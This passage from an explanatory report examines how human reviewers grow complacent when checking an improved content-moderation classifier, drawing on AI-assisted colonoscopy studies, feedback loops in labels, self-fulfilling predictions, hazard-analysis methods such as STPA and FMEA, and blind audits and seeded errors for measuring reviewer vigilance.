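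Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the estimated fall almost unchanged. But the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients, and the adjustment could not correct for unrecorded differences. Sánchez also suggests seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Detection fell at all four centres, but most at the two where it had been highest, which can happen when an unusually good period ends. Based on the published breakdown of doctors by sex, five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the fall.

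The harm to patients is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so the doctors may have missed mainly lower-risk growths. But advanced adenomas were rare enough that the study might not have detected a modest change.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits rather than their skills, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift much in a few months. If so, the doctors were also unlikely to forget how to find adenomas in that time. It seems more plausible that they had got used to the AI's markings and searched less actively on the days without them. People can reverse such a habit much faster than a loss of skill.

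In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors with a reliable detector might give less attention to spotting growths and more to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. This could be a sensible way to work while the AI is on. To test this explanation, researchers would need to know whether those other parts improved, but the Polish study did not record even how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. In a reply printed with the letter, three of the original researchers describe the study as hypothesis-generating and not definitive.

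#### A follow-up in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors as they worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) of 5 millimetres or more, across 5,013 colonoscopies.

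| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while it was on, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is below that interval, so a lasting fall of that size looks unlikely in Norway.

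The less experienced doctors, as a group, seem to have kept part of their improvement, but this is another effect of which doctors did the colonoscopies. Those with high detection rates did more of them in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. Only two of the seven did better after the AI than before it, and the group's improvement disappeared once the researchers allowed for who did each colonoscopy.

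The two studies can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had permanently lost access to the AI, while Budzyń and colleagues tested them on days without AI during a period when they regularly used it. A habit of relying on the AI could lower detection on days without it, then fade once doctors know that it won't come back. The Norwegian study also counted only larger polyps, so it could have missed a decline limited to small ones. And the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it.

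Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result a reassuring signal. But doctors can improve through ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by the AI.

For the moderation team, the Polish study is closer to a brief outage, when reviewers who normally see the classifier's verdicts must work without them for an afternoon, while the Norwegian study is closer to a platform abandoning its classifier. Present evidence suggests that the outage is the greater worry. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend periods of practice without AI, which might help.

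### Feedback loops

Platforms need examples with known answers, called labels, to train and test a classifier. The cheapest source is the moderation team's own past decisions. But those decisions depend partly on the classifier outputs the reviewers saw. This creates a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs shape the data later used to train or evaluate it. Here is how the loop works with classifier B and the inattentive reviewers from the original example, who never overturn a correct verdict.

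1. Classifier B judges 10,000 posts and gets 500 wrong.
2. The reviewers correct 75 of those errors and approve the other 425.
3. The platform stores all 10,000 final decisions as labels, including the 425 wrong ones.
4. The platform tests B by comparing its verdicts with the labels. They differ on only 75 posts, so B appears to be 99.25% accurate. Its true accuracy is 95%.

In general, the test reports an error rate of

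ec + (1 − e)w

because it counts only the verdicts that reviewers changed, whether or not they were right to change them. An error that reviewers approve counts as a success. The reported accuracy therefore depends on the reviewers as well as the classifier, and it improves when they stop checking.

| What the platform tests | Labels come from | Reported accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
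| Classifier A | A's verdicts, with 60% of errors corrected | 94% | 90% |
| Classifier B | B's verdicts, with 15% of errors corrected | 99.25% | 95% |
| Classifier B | B's verdicts, with no errors corrected | 100% | 95% |
| A flawless classifier | B's verdicts, with 15% of errors corrected | 95.75% | 100% |

Upgrading from A to B halves the true error rate but cuts the reported rate to an eighth. The problem shown in the last row may do the most damage in the long run. A flawless classifier would disagree with all 425 wrong labels, so it would appear to make more than five times as many mistakes as B, and a platform that used this test to choose its next classifier would reject it.

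#### How the loop can feed itself

The false accuracy figure can also make even conscientious reviewers perform worse. The careful reviewer described earlier, who always uses the best cut-off for overturning a verdict, corrects 32% of B's errors and ends up with about 405 wrong decisions in 10,000 posts.

Now suppose the platform tells the reviewer that B errs on only 0.75% of posts, the figure from its test. The reviewer sensibly demands much stronger evidence before overturning a verdict, and corrects only about 7% of B's errors. About 465 posts now end up wrong. When the platform repeats the test with the new decisions as labels, B's reported error rate falls to 0.4%. If the reviewer believes that figure too, the reported rate falls to 0.2% in the next round, even though B has not changed and the reviewer is still checking posts. The process can't end up with more than the 500 errors B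 makes alone, but B's reported accuracy approaches 100%.

Training on the same labels can carry the errors into the next classifier. Suppose that 100 posts contain threats in a new slang, and B marks all of them as harmless. If reviewers catch 15, then 85 would be labeled harmless and 15 labeled threats. A new classifier that can't tell the posts apart will learn the more common label and let all 100 through. If reviewers had caught 60, it would have learned to treat them all as threats. So if the correction rate drops from 60% to 40%, the next version could repeat a mistake that it would otherwise have fixed.

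Real platforms have some protection, because people appeal against wrongful removals and users may report threats that moderators missed. These corrections help only if they reach the stored labels, and they won't cover errors that nobody complains about. If people label an independent audit sample without seeing the classifier's verdicts, those verdicts can't influence the labels used to test it.

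The same problem can arise outside moderation, in code review. He and colleagues warn that the share of pull requests that merge is weak evidence of quality once review becomes lenient or automated, because reviewers decide what merges. An evaluation needs some evidence that doesn't come from the people or machines being evaluated.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

Better labelling can fix contaminated labels, but a self-fulfilling prediction is harder to detect because every label can be right. The model predicts a bad outcome, people act on the prediction, and their action helps cause that outcome. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can happen in medicine. A prediction model can change which patients get treatment, harm those patients, and still appear accurate afterwards.

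Suppose a hospital treats 500 strong patients and 500 frail ones for the same disease. Of the strong patients, 80% survive. Of the frail patients, 40% survive with treatment, but only 20% would survive without it. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts that strong patients will live and frail patients will die. It is right about 400 of the strong patients and 300 of the frail ones, so its accuracy is 70%.

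The hospital then reserves treatment for patients the model predicts will live. The strong patients do as well as before, but only 100 of the frail patients survive instead of 200. The model's prediction that frail patients will die is now right for 400 of them. A routine check would show that the model's accuracy has risen to 80%, even though 100 more patients have died.

The mistake was to treat a prediction about survival as advice about treatment. The model correctly learned that most frail patients die, but not what would happen to them without treatment, because the hospital had treated everyone. In this example, treatment doubles a frail patient's chance of survival. The same model and policy would have harmed nobody if treatment had made no difference.

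A check of the model's calibration, meaning how well its stated probabilities match what happens, could detect the change. The records implied that 40% of frail patients would survive, but only 20% did. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on recent data. The new model would give frail patients a 20% chance of survival, which would match the outcomes and make the decision not to treat them look even more reasonable. Perfect calibration before and after launch doesn't prove that a model is useful either, because if survival in each group still matches the original predictions, using the model has not changed survival in either group.

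Using the same model helpfully can make it look worse. Suppose the hospital instead gives extra care to the patients the model predicts will die, raising survival among the frail from 40% to 60%.

| What the hospital does for frail patients | Frail patients who survive, out of 500 | Model's accuracy on all 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treats them as before | 200 | 70% |
| Withholds treatment | 100 | 80% |
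| Adds extra care | 300 | 60% |

A hospital that picked the policy with the highest model accuracy would withhold treatment, and 200 more patients would die than if it had given extra care.

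## Identifying possible harms before launch

The hospital that withheld treatment from frail patients could have foreseen the extra deaths if somebody had asked, before launch, what staff would do with the model's predictions. Several methods prompt teams to ask such questions early, starting from the people a system affects, the model's performance, each part that might fail, or how people and machines control one another. The starting point largely determines whether an analyst would notice the problem with classifier B.

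### Starting from the people affected

In Microsoft's harms modelling, a team identifies stakeholders, meaning everyone the product could affect, and works through a catalogue of nearly 40 types of harm, each with its own questions. Under "overreliance on safety features", the team considers how the product could reduce appropriate human oversight. Under "skill degradation and complacency", the example is pilots who trained only on instruments and can't judge their aircraft's true orientation. The team then rates the harms, seeks more information from the stakeholders, and develops hypotheses about how to address the worst harms.

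A platform that took the question about oversight seriously might well realise that reviewers could check a classifier's output less as the classifier improved. But the catalogue doesn't explain how that would happen or how far checking would have to fall before it mattered, so the team would have little basis for rating its probability.

Thinking up harms is slow, and *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that does part of the work. The user describes a planned system, and a language model suggests stakeholders. The tool then pairs each stakeholder with each of 16 kinds of AI error, such as a single false alarm or a repeated miss. Each pair becomes an unfinished story, for example about someone whose harmless post the system has labelled toxic. Paid crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 finish the stories by describing how that person might be harmed.

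The researchers tried this on five systems, including a content moderation classifier, and obtained 4,113 examples of harm. They judged only 7% to be nonsense or not harms. For the moderation classifier, missed toxic posts led to more examples of groups being demeaned or stereotyped, while false alarms led to more examples of people losing opportunities or resources. Crowd workers and GPT-3 together covered about 18 kinds of harm per stakeholder, compared with 13 or 14 for either alone, although the combined set also contained more examples.

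Nine specialists in responsible AI then reviewed the results, and all found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One admitted forgetting about the moderators themselves. Some worried that the tool replaces thinking up harms with reading hundreds of them.

All 16 behaviours in the grid are errors, so nobody writes a story about what happens after a classifier has been right for weeks. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that the tool covers only harms from problematic AI behaviour. A platform could add a column for "the classifier has been right 200 times in a row", but only if it already suspected that a run of correct verdicts could be dangerous.

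### Starting from the technology

Some products are a bad idea because the model can't be good enough for the job. In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) ask teams to compare the performance they can realistically expect with the performance the task requires. For example, moderately accurate speech recognition is fine for voicemail but not for court transcripts. The researchers studied 774 AI applications, 261 of which were cases of harm, and drew up seven charts that plot risk factors against one another. They have tried the charts on six case studies so far and call this a preliminary assessment.

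This approach would favour the upgrade if applied to the classifier alone, because B is more accurate than A. Applying it to the whole process could reveal the problem. Suppose the platform can tolerate wrong decisions on 4% of posts, and reviewers never spoil a correct verdict. The classifier's error rate can then be at most 4%/(1 − c), where c is the share of its errors that reviewers correct. If reviewers correct 60% of errors, the limit is 10%, which A just meets. If they correct 15%, the limit is about 4.7%, and B fails with its 5% error rate. The required accuracy therefore depends on how reviewers respond to the classifier's actual accuracy.

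Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an older engineering method, used on the space shuttle and in nuclear power plants. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out its steps. The analyst lists what each part or step should do and how it could go wrong. Each failure then gets three scores from 1 to 10, for how severe its effects are, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. The product of the three is the risk priority number, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. (The paper's own list has the detection scale running the other way, which would rank easily caught failures as the most urgent.)

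In an invented example, a team scores the failure "the classifier marks a threat as harmless". For classifier A, it gives 8 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 4 for detection, since reviewers catch most errors. Multiplying these gives a risk number of 192. Classifier B makes the error less often, so occurrence drops to 5, and the risk number falls to 160 if detection stays at 4. But if reviewers check B less, the detection score should rise, perhaps to 8, which would bring the risk number to 320.

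An analyst who thought of this scenario could easily enter it in an FMEA, or could add "the reviewer approves a wrong verdict" as a failure of the review step. But the analyst scores occurrence and detection separately, and no step prompts them to consider whether improving one could worsen the other.

### How STPA works

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), STPA reflects the view that many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between components that are all working correctly.

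In STPA, a controller is any person or machine that acts on something else and receives feedback about it. Its process model is what it treats as true. A controller that functions perfectly can still do something disastrous if its process model is false. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft lander. Vibration from the unfolding legs set off the touchdown signal while the lander was still in the air. The computer's process model then wrongly placed the lander on the ground, so the computer shut down the thrusters, as its rules required, and the lander crashed.

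*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains the four steps of the analysis for people working on real systems. The analyst first defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and works out causal scenarios that explain why somebody might take those actions.

### STPA on the moderation team

**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. *E-LENS* (2025) defines a hazard as a state in which no loss has happened yet but one could follow. The platform might name three losses: people suffer from threats and abuse (L1), people lose the chance to say things the rules allow (L2), and users stop trusting the platform (L3). It might then list three hazards.

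- H1: a post that breaks the rules stays online after review. This can lead to L1 and L3.
- H2: a harmless post is offline after review. This can lead to L2 and L3.
- H3: a post waits too long for a decision. This can lead to all three losses.

**Control structure.** The analyst next sets out who controls what, and what they find out afterwards.

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
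| Managers | Choose the classifier, set reviewers' instructions and hourly targets | Classifier's test score, posts cleared per hour, share of verdicts overturned, appeals |
| Classifier | Suggests "keep" or "remove" for each post | None during a shift, new labels when the platform retrains it |
| Reviewer | Approves or overturns each verdict | The post, the verdict, and occasionally the result of an appeal |

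The last row already shows a weakness. Reviewers usually hear nothing more about a verdict they approve, whether it was right or wrong.

**Unsafe control actions.** Failing to take an action can be unsafe, and so can taking it when it shouldn't be taken, at the wrong time, or for too long or too short a time. Here is how this applies to the reviewer's job of checking each verdict and overturning it if it is wrong.

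| What is unsafe | Example | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the action | The reviewer approves a wrong verdict | H1, H2 |
| Somebody takes it when they shouldn't | The reviewer overturns a correct verdict | H1, H2 |
| The timing is wrong | The reviewer overturns a wrong "keep" after the threat has spread | H3 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The reviewer stops reading before the line with the threat, or rereads an easy post while others wait | H1, H2, H3 |

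The analyst would do the same for the classifier and for the managers, who could raise the hourly target while reviewers still need the time.

**Causal scenarios.** The analyst then works around the control loop, looking for reasons each unsafe action might happen. Reasons for "the reviewer approves a wrong verdict" could include the following.

| Where the trouble starts | Scenario |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's beliefs | The reviewer takes the verdict to be right because past verdicts were right |
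| The reviewer's incentives | The reviewer has doubts, but earns more by clearing posts than by checking them |
| The feedback | The screen leaves out the conversation that makes the post a threat |
| The managers' instructions | Managers raise the hourly target because the new classifier is better |
| The software | The reviewer presses "overturn", but the system records an approval |

Only the last scenario requires something to break. The scenario about past verdicts draws on the mechanisms behind complacency, and the control loop shows how the problem could grow. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors finds a wrong verdict in about one of every 17 posts with classifier A, and in one of every 33 with classifier B. The reviewer rightly concludes that B is better and relaxes a little. The reviewer doesn't count the errors they now miss, so B seems even better. By the time the reviewer catches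 only 15% of errors, they find a wrong verdict in about one of every 133 posts, and B looks as accurate to them as it did in the test that used reviewers' decisions as labels.

Unlike the lander's computer, which received a false signal, this reviewer sees only accurate information. But they miss the evidence that would correct their belief because they are not paying attention.

#### Why testing the parts can miss it

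Suppose the platform tests each component separately. It finds that classifier B is wrong on 5% of posts, and that reviewers working with classifier A catch 60% of errors. Both results are correct. Combining them gives a predicted error rate of 2%, or 200 wrong decisions in every 10,000, but the actual number in the invented example is 425. The prediction is wrong because it assumes that reviewers catch the same share of errors with B as with A.

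STPA shows that the platform should consider whether reviewers will relax, but doesn't establish that they will. It also depends on the analyst's skill. An analyst who had never heard of complacency might fill in the row about beliefs with something else. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to construct causal scenarios, partly because beginners may get stuck at this step and partly because analysts need a way to find gaps.

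### From a scenario to a prediction

"Reviewers may become complacent" is hard to prove wrong. To be useful after launch, the scenario needs a direction, a size, a time and an indicator. For example:

*Between 4 and 12 weeks after classifier B replaces classifier A, reviewers will correct less than 20% of a fixed set of wrong verdicts, down from 60% before the change.*

The size of the predicted drop comes from the break-even point in the original example. If the prediction said only that the rate would fall, a drop from 60% to 58% would confirm it, even though the process would then leave 210 errors instead of 400. The start date allows for the fact that reviewers may check an unfamiliar classifier closely at first. The indicator uses a fixed set of errors because the rate would also fall if B had only eliminated the errors that are easy to catch.

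The break-even point also depends on the wrongful override rate. In the version of the example where that rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, A's process leaves 580 errors. B's would leave about 548 even if reviewers corrected none of B's mistakes, so the upgrade would reduce total errors however far the correction rate fell. The team should therefore also predict the wrongful override rate and the total error rate.

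It could also give the prediction a probability, such as 30%. A single launch can't show whether that figure was right, but about three in ten of the predictions a team rates at 30% should come true. A team that records its predictions and their outcomes can find out whether it worries too much or too little. Testing the prediction requires cases with known answers. The platform should prepare these before the upgrade, because afterwards it will be too late to measure how reviewers worked with A.

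### How well do the methods work?

Much of the evidence concerns whether people like the methods. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies, and asked for their first impressions of FMEA and STPA. The interviewees liked the structure of both. They noticed that FMEA has no systematic way to consider how people interact with a model, and one research scientist thought STPA would help show how a model "fits into a larger decision-making process".

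Some interviewees thought assigning probabilities to social harms seemed like guesswork, and one product manager said the methods were very far from the company's engineering culture. Nobody in the study analysed a real system, and the interviews were too short to get adequate feedback on causal scenarios, the step that produced the prediction about classifier B.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) goes further by adapting STPA for AI in a guideline called PHASE, which it applies to three real cases and tests with graduate students. It concludes that the method helps analysts account for changes in a system over time, which the moderation scenario requires. The study shows that people can apply the method, but not that it helps them find more of the harms that later happen.

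Researchers often evaluate responsible AI tools for usability and not for whether they achieve their purpose, according to a systematic review by Berman, Goyal and Madaio cited in *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velazquez, 2025). The AHA! study has the same limitation, since it measured whether the harms made sense and not whether any occurred.

#### Comparing foresight with later events

Two recent studies compare risks that people had written down with recorded incidents, but neither tests any of these methods. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 model cards, documents in which developers describe the models they share. Only 64,116 had a section about risks, and 96% of those sections were exact duplicates. From the remaining sections, they extracted 2,863 distinct risks and compared them with risks from academic work and with 869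 incidents.

Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, which made up more than half of the recorded harms. Researchers wrote more about governance, society and human agency, which made up less than 15%. Both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Rao and colleagues suggest these risks are hard to foresee because they depend on unpredictable human behaviour. A reviewer's response to a better classifier is similarly unpredictable. Judging researchers' concerns against recorded harms may be unfair, though, because slow social harms seldom become recorded incidents.

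The timing is clearer in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which checked what companies had disclosed before each incident. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers looked for the same type of risk in the company's filings before and after the event. For half of the incidents, it appeared in neither. The filings covered 67% of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on.

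A company may have foreseen a harm and left it out because investors wouldn't care, so these figures don't measure foresight alone. They also depend on how broadly the researchers define a risk. If any mention of any AI harm counts as a match, the share of missed incidents falls from 50% to 26%. But almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI, which would hardly have helped anyone prevent a particular incident. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 1% of incidents led to a revision that specifically mentioned what had happened.

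A proper test would have separate teams analyse the same product with different methods before launch, seal the results, and compare them with what happened a year later. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as hits. AHA! produced 878 examples for the moderation scenario alone, and a list that long will contain something close to almost any later incident.

### What incident records leave out

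Integration harm, which a system can cause while working as intended, is the category closest to displaced workload. Hoffmann gives the example of ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that the Chicago police introduced in 2016. An evaluation in 2024 found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers took longer to reach people who had called 911 and were less likely to arrest the perpetrator. Starbucks used scheduling software that matched staff to predicted customer numbers but gave workers unpredictable hours and incomes.

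Both systems did what their buyers wanted. Testing the gunfire detector more thoroughly would not have shown the delay, which somebody saw only by looking at the rest of the police's work.

Incident records do capture some failures of attention. Hoffmann describes dozens of crashes involving driver-assistance systems. The American road safety agency blamed "automation complacency", which it attributed partly to the cars' design. In many cases, the system handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact. A crash has a date, a place and a victim, so it reaches the news and then the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on journalists' reports.

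The moderation team's decline would probably leave no such trace, because each extra mistake the team makes with B looks like an ordinary one. If a newspaper reported one of the threats left online, the database would most likely record that the AI had missed it. The entry would not show that reviewers used to catch such posts, or that the decline began with an upgrade.

A platform can use incident records to show that a mechanism of harm exists, but not to estimate how common it is. In Hoffmann's random sample of 200 incidents, 89 involved AI failures, more than any other mechanism, but this doesn't show that AI failures cause the most harm. Hoffmann warns that news coverage favours dramatic events, so integration harm may be underrepresented, and that gradual harms, such as over-reliance's effect on education, rarely appear as incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident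 monitoring* (2026) likewise treats recorded incidents as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm.

### Can anyone list unintended effects in advance?

When asked about harm, companies often say that they can't anticipate everything. In CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond argues that this becomes an excuse for not anticipating anything. He recommends looking at past incidents, changing assumptions about the product to see what follows, and asking people who know the field to write scenarios.

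The companies have a point, because nobody can list every event. But the ways in which automation changes people's work recur, and a team can ask about each of them without knowing which event will follow:

- What will people stop checking if the system is usually right?
- Who bears the effort of checking, and who benefits from it?
- Which step will receive more work, and does it have the staff?
- Who will have to work without the system, and when do they practise?
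- Do the system's outputs affect the data used to judge it?
- Could acting on a prediction help make it come true?

The question about workload could have led the Chicago police to measure response times from the first day. But the right question is easy to pick out in hindsight, and the same list would also have raised concerns that came to nothing. Asking questions takes little effort, but a team can't measure everything, so it has to choose what to measure.

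Past cases can help with that choice if the team looks for the right kind of similarity. Farsight, a tool for people designing AI applications, finds incident reports whose wording resembles the designer's instructions to the model. *RiskLens* (2026) instead examines how a product's technical, operational and user-facing features can help rank past incidents. For the moderation team, the most useful precedent might be the English exam in which staff confirmed the verdicts of voice-recognition software. As in moderation, software flagged cases and people approved its decisions, even though the exam had nothing to do with social media.

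The size of an effect mostly can't be predicted before launch. The analysis of the moderation team shows that a fall below 20% would matter, but not whether the rate will fall to 50% or to 15%. Mechanisms can also combine in ways that are hard to foresee, as when managers raise targets just as reviewers begin to relax. And a mechanism that nobody has seen before won't be on any list.

General-purpose systems are even harder to analyse. The people Rismani and colleagues interviewed questioned how FMEA or STPA could work for a language model with no defined use, or many different uses. The developer of such a model can't draw the control structure of every team that will adopt it, so each organisation that deploys it would need to do its own analysis.

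## Measuring the effect on the whole process

A platform that wants to check its prediction about classifier B can already tell how often reviewers agree with the classifier, because its software logs every verdict and every decision. The table shows this agreement rate for three situations from the original example, in which reviewers never overturn a correct verdict.

| Situation | Verdicts overturned, out of 10,000 | Agreement | Errors left |
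|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, reviewers catch 60% of errors | 600 | 94% | 400 |
| Classifier B, reviewers still catch 60% | 300 | 97% | 200 |
| Classifier B, reviewers catch 15% | 75 | 99.25% | 425 |

Agreement rises whether the upgrade halves the remaining errors or adds to them. The overturn rate is the misleading error rate from the feedback loop, ec + (1 − e)w, and it depends on three unknowns. Even if w is zero, an overturn rate of 0.75% could come from a classifier that errs on 5% of posts and reviewers who catch 15% of its errors, or from a classifier that errs on 1.25% and reviewers who catch 60%. To tell these cases apart, the platform has to measure the classifier's error rate using something other than its reviewers' ordinary decisions.

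Published measures offer limited help. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collects 791 measures that computing researchers had proposed for checking AI systems against ethical principles. About 57% assess the model, 43% its output, and 25% the interaction between the user and the output (some measures count more than once). Even this last group includes acceptance rates, which have the same weakness as agreement.

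### Blind audits

In a blind audit, moderators judge a random sample of past posts again without seeing the classifier's verdict or the first reviewer's decision. If their answers are right, the platform can estimate the model error rate e, the correction rate c, the wrongful override rate w and the residual error R from this sample.

The drawback is that most verdicts in the sample are correct. An audit of 1,000 posts would find about 100 errors by A but only 50 by B, and the estimate of c depends entirely on those 50. If reviewers had caught 15% of them, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points. The same audit gives a much more precise estimate of w, because about 950 of B's verdicts in the sample are correct.

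Auditors' mistakes can also make reviewers look complacent. Suppose that auditors misjudge 3% of posts at random, and that reviewers catch 60% of errors with either classifier. In an audit of 10,000 posts judged by A, the auditors would list 1,240 errors, of which 970 are real and 270 are correct verdicts that they misjudged. The reviewers would have overturned 582 of the real errors and none of the correct verdicts, so their correction rate would appear to be 47%. With B, they would have overturned 291 of 770 listed errors, or 38%. The apparent rate drops by nine points although the reviewers haven't changed, because misjudged verdicts make up a larger share of the list when real errors are rarer. The platform can avoid most of this by having a second auditor check every listed error.

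An AI auditor would be cheaper, but it may share the classifier's mistakes. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, compared the scores that AI systems and people gave to papers submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores. Human reviewers are inconsistent, so the low correlation with their scores does not prove the AI scores wrong. But a platform shouldn't take agreement between two AI systems as evidence that either is right.

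### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a case with a known wrong verdict that the platform places among a reviewer's ordinary work. The share of seeds that reviewers correct estimates c for errors of that kind. The platform decides how many seeds to use, so it doesn't have to search thousands of posts for natural errors. If it uses the same kinds of seeds before and after the upgrade, they can also serve as the fixed set of wrong verdicts in its prediction. Copies of old posts make the best seeds, because a reviewer's decision about them affects nobody.

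Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, and the security screener presses a button if they notice something suspicious. A message then tells the screener whether they caught an inserted image, missed one, or flagged a bag without one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). In the European Union, screeners who catch too few of the images must take extra training.

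*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed four years of results from one European airport, where 728 screeners were shown about 1.2 million inserted images. To test whether scores on these images reflect real performance, the study compared them with the results of almost 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of these items. A score one standard deviation higher on the inserted images was associated with about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item, equivalent to going from a 79% chance to about 85%. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation in one set of data and none in another.

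The scores can help an airport compare screeners or periods, but they don't give the true miss rate, because screeners caught a larger share of the inserted images than of the real items. Some of the images were probably unrealistically easy. The results support seeding as a test of how well people search, but they don't show that it can detect reliance on a machine's verdict, because the X-ray machines in the study had no automated detection of explosives.

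#### When seeds mislead

Reviewers may recognise the seeds. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 inserted images from their own airport. They rated 34% as having a visible flaw or showing an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but only 8% of images of bags. On a platform, a similarly unrealistic seed might be a holiday photo marked as a threat.

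If a third of the seeds are obvious and reviewers catch all of them, a true correction rate of 40% is measured as 60%. A real fall from 60% to 40% is then measured as a smaller fall, from 73% to 60%, which is harder to detect. Repeated seeds also distort the measured rate. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell how much of the rise came from better skills and how much from familiar images. The platform should therefore show each seed to a reviewer only once.

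People may also work differently because they know about the test. If a platform seeds errors for just one month, it may measure only how carefully people work during that month. Seeding errors all the time means the platform tests the process it actually runs, but it also makes errors more common. Adding 97 seeded errors to 10,000 of B's posts raises the share of wrong verdicts from 5% to 5.9%, which probably matters little. With a classifier that errs on 0.1% of posts, the same seeds would make wrong verdicts about ten times as common, and might remove the rare-target effect that the platform was trying to measure.

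Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback adds another risk, because screeners who learn that a bag contains no inserted image may assume it is safe. This is one reason airports still need covert tests. Rewarding people for the seeds they catch could also distort the scores, because Holstein and colleagues found that a fixed bonus for independent decisions led some people to pursue the bonus in ways that made them less accurate.

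Finally, seeds may not resemble the classifier's mistakes. The best source of seeds is the classifier's own past errors, which a blind audit can supply. Even then, the platform may need two sets. One should contain the same kinds of error before and after the upgrade, to show whether reviewers have changed. The other should match the kinds and proportions of errors that B makes, to estimate how many errors the new process leaves.

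#### How many seeds a platform needs

The number depends mostly on how large a fall the platform wants to detect. If reviewers correct a share p₁ of seeds before the upgrade and p₂ afterwards, and p̄ is the average of the two, the number of seeds needed in each period is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real change of the assumed size. For a fall from 60% to 40%, p̄ is 0.5 and n is about 97. The table's last column shows how many of classifier B's posts a blind audit must cover to find the same number of natural errors.

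| Fall in the correction rate | Seeds in each period | Posts to audit after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 60% to 20% | 23 | 460 |
| 60% to 40% | 97 | 1,940 |
| 60% to 50% | 388 | 7,760 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,534 | 30,680 |

Detecting a fall half as large takes roughly four times as many seeds, so a small team could catch a collapse in checking but would probably miss a slight decline. Detecting a fall is easier than confirming the platform's prediction that the rate would drop below 20%. If reviewers caught 15% of 97 seeds, the margin of error would be seven percentage points, so the true rate could still be 22%.

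The formula treats every seed as independent evidence, but some reviewers catch more errors than others. Suppose each of ten reviewers sees about ten seeds, and differences between reviewers account for 5% of the variation in results. If different people worked in the two periods, the platform would need about 45% more seeds, or roughly 140 per period. If the same people worked in both, the stable differences between them would largely cancel out.

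Judging individual reviewers takes far more seeds than measuring a team's average. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than luck, such as getting easy images. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.8 took 159 images per screener in the first six months but 324 in the last six, when average scores had risen and screeners differed less. A platform with ten reviewers might therefore need about 100 seeds in total to detect a change in the team's average, but well over 1,000 to decide fairly who needs retraining.

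### Finding out what changed

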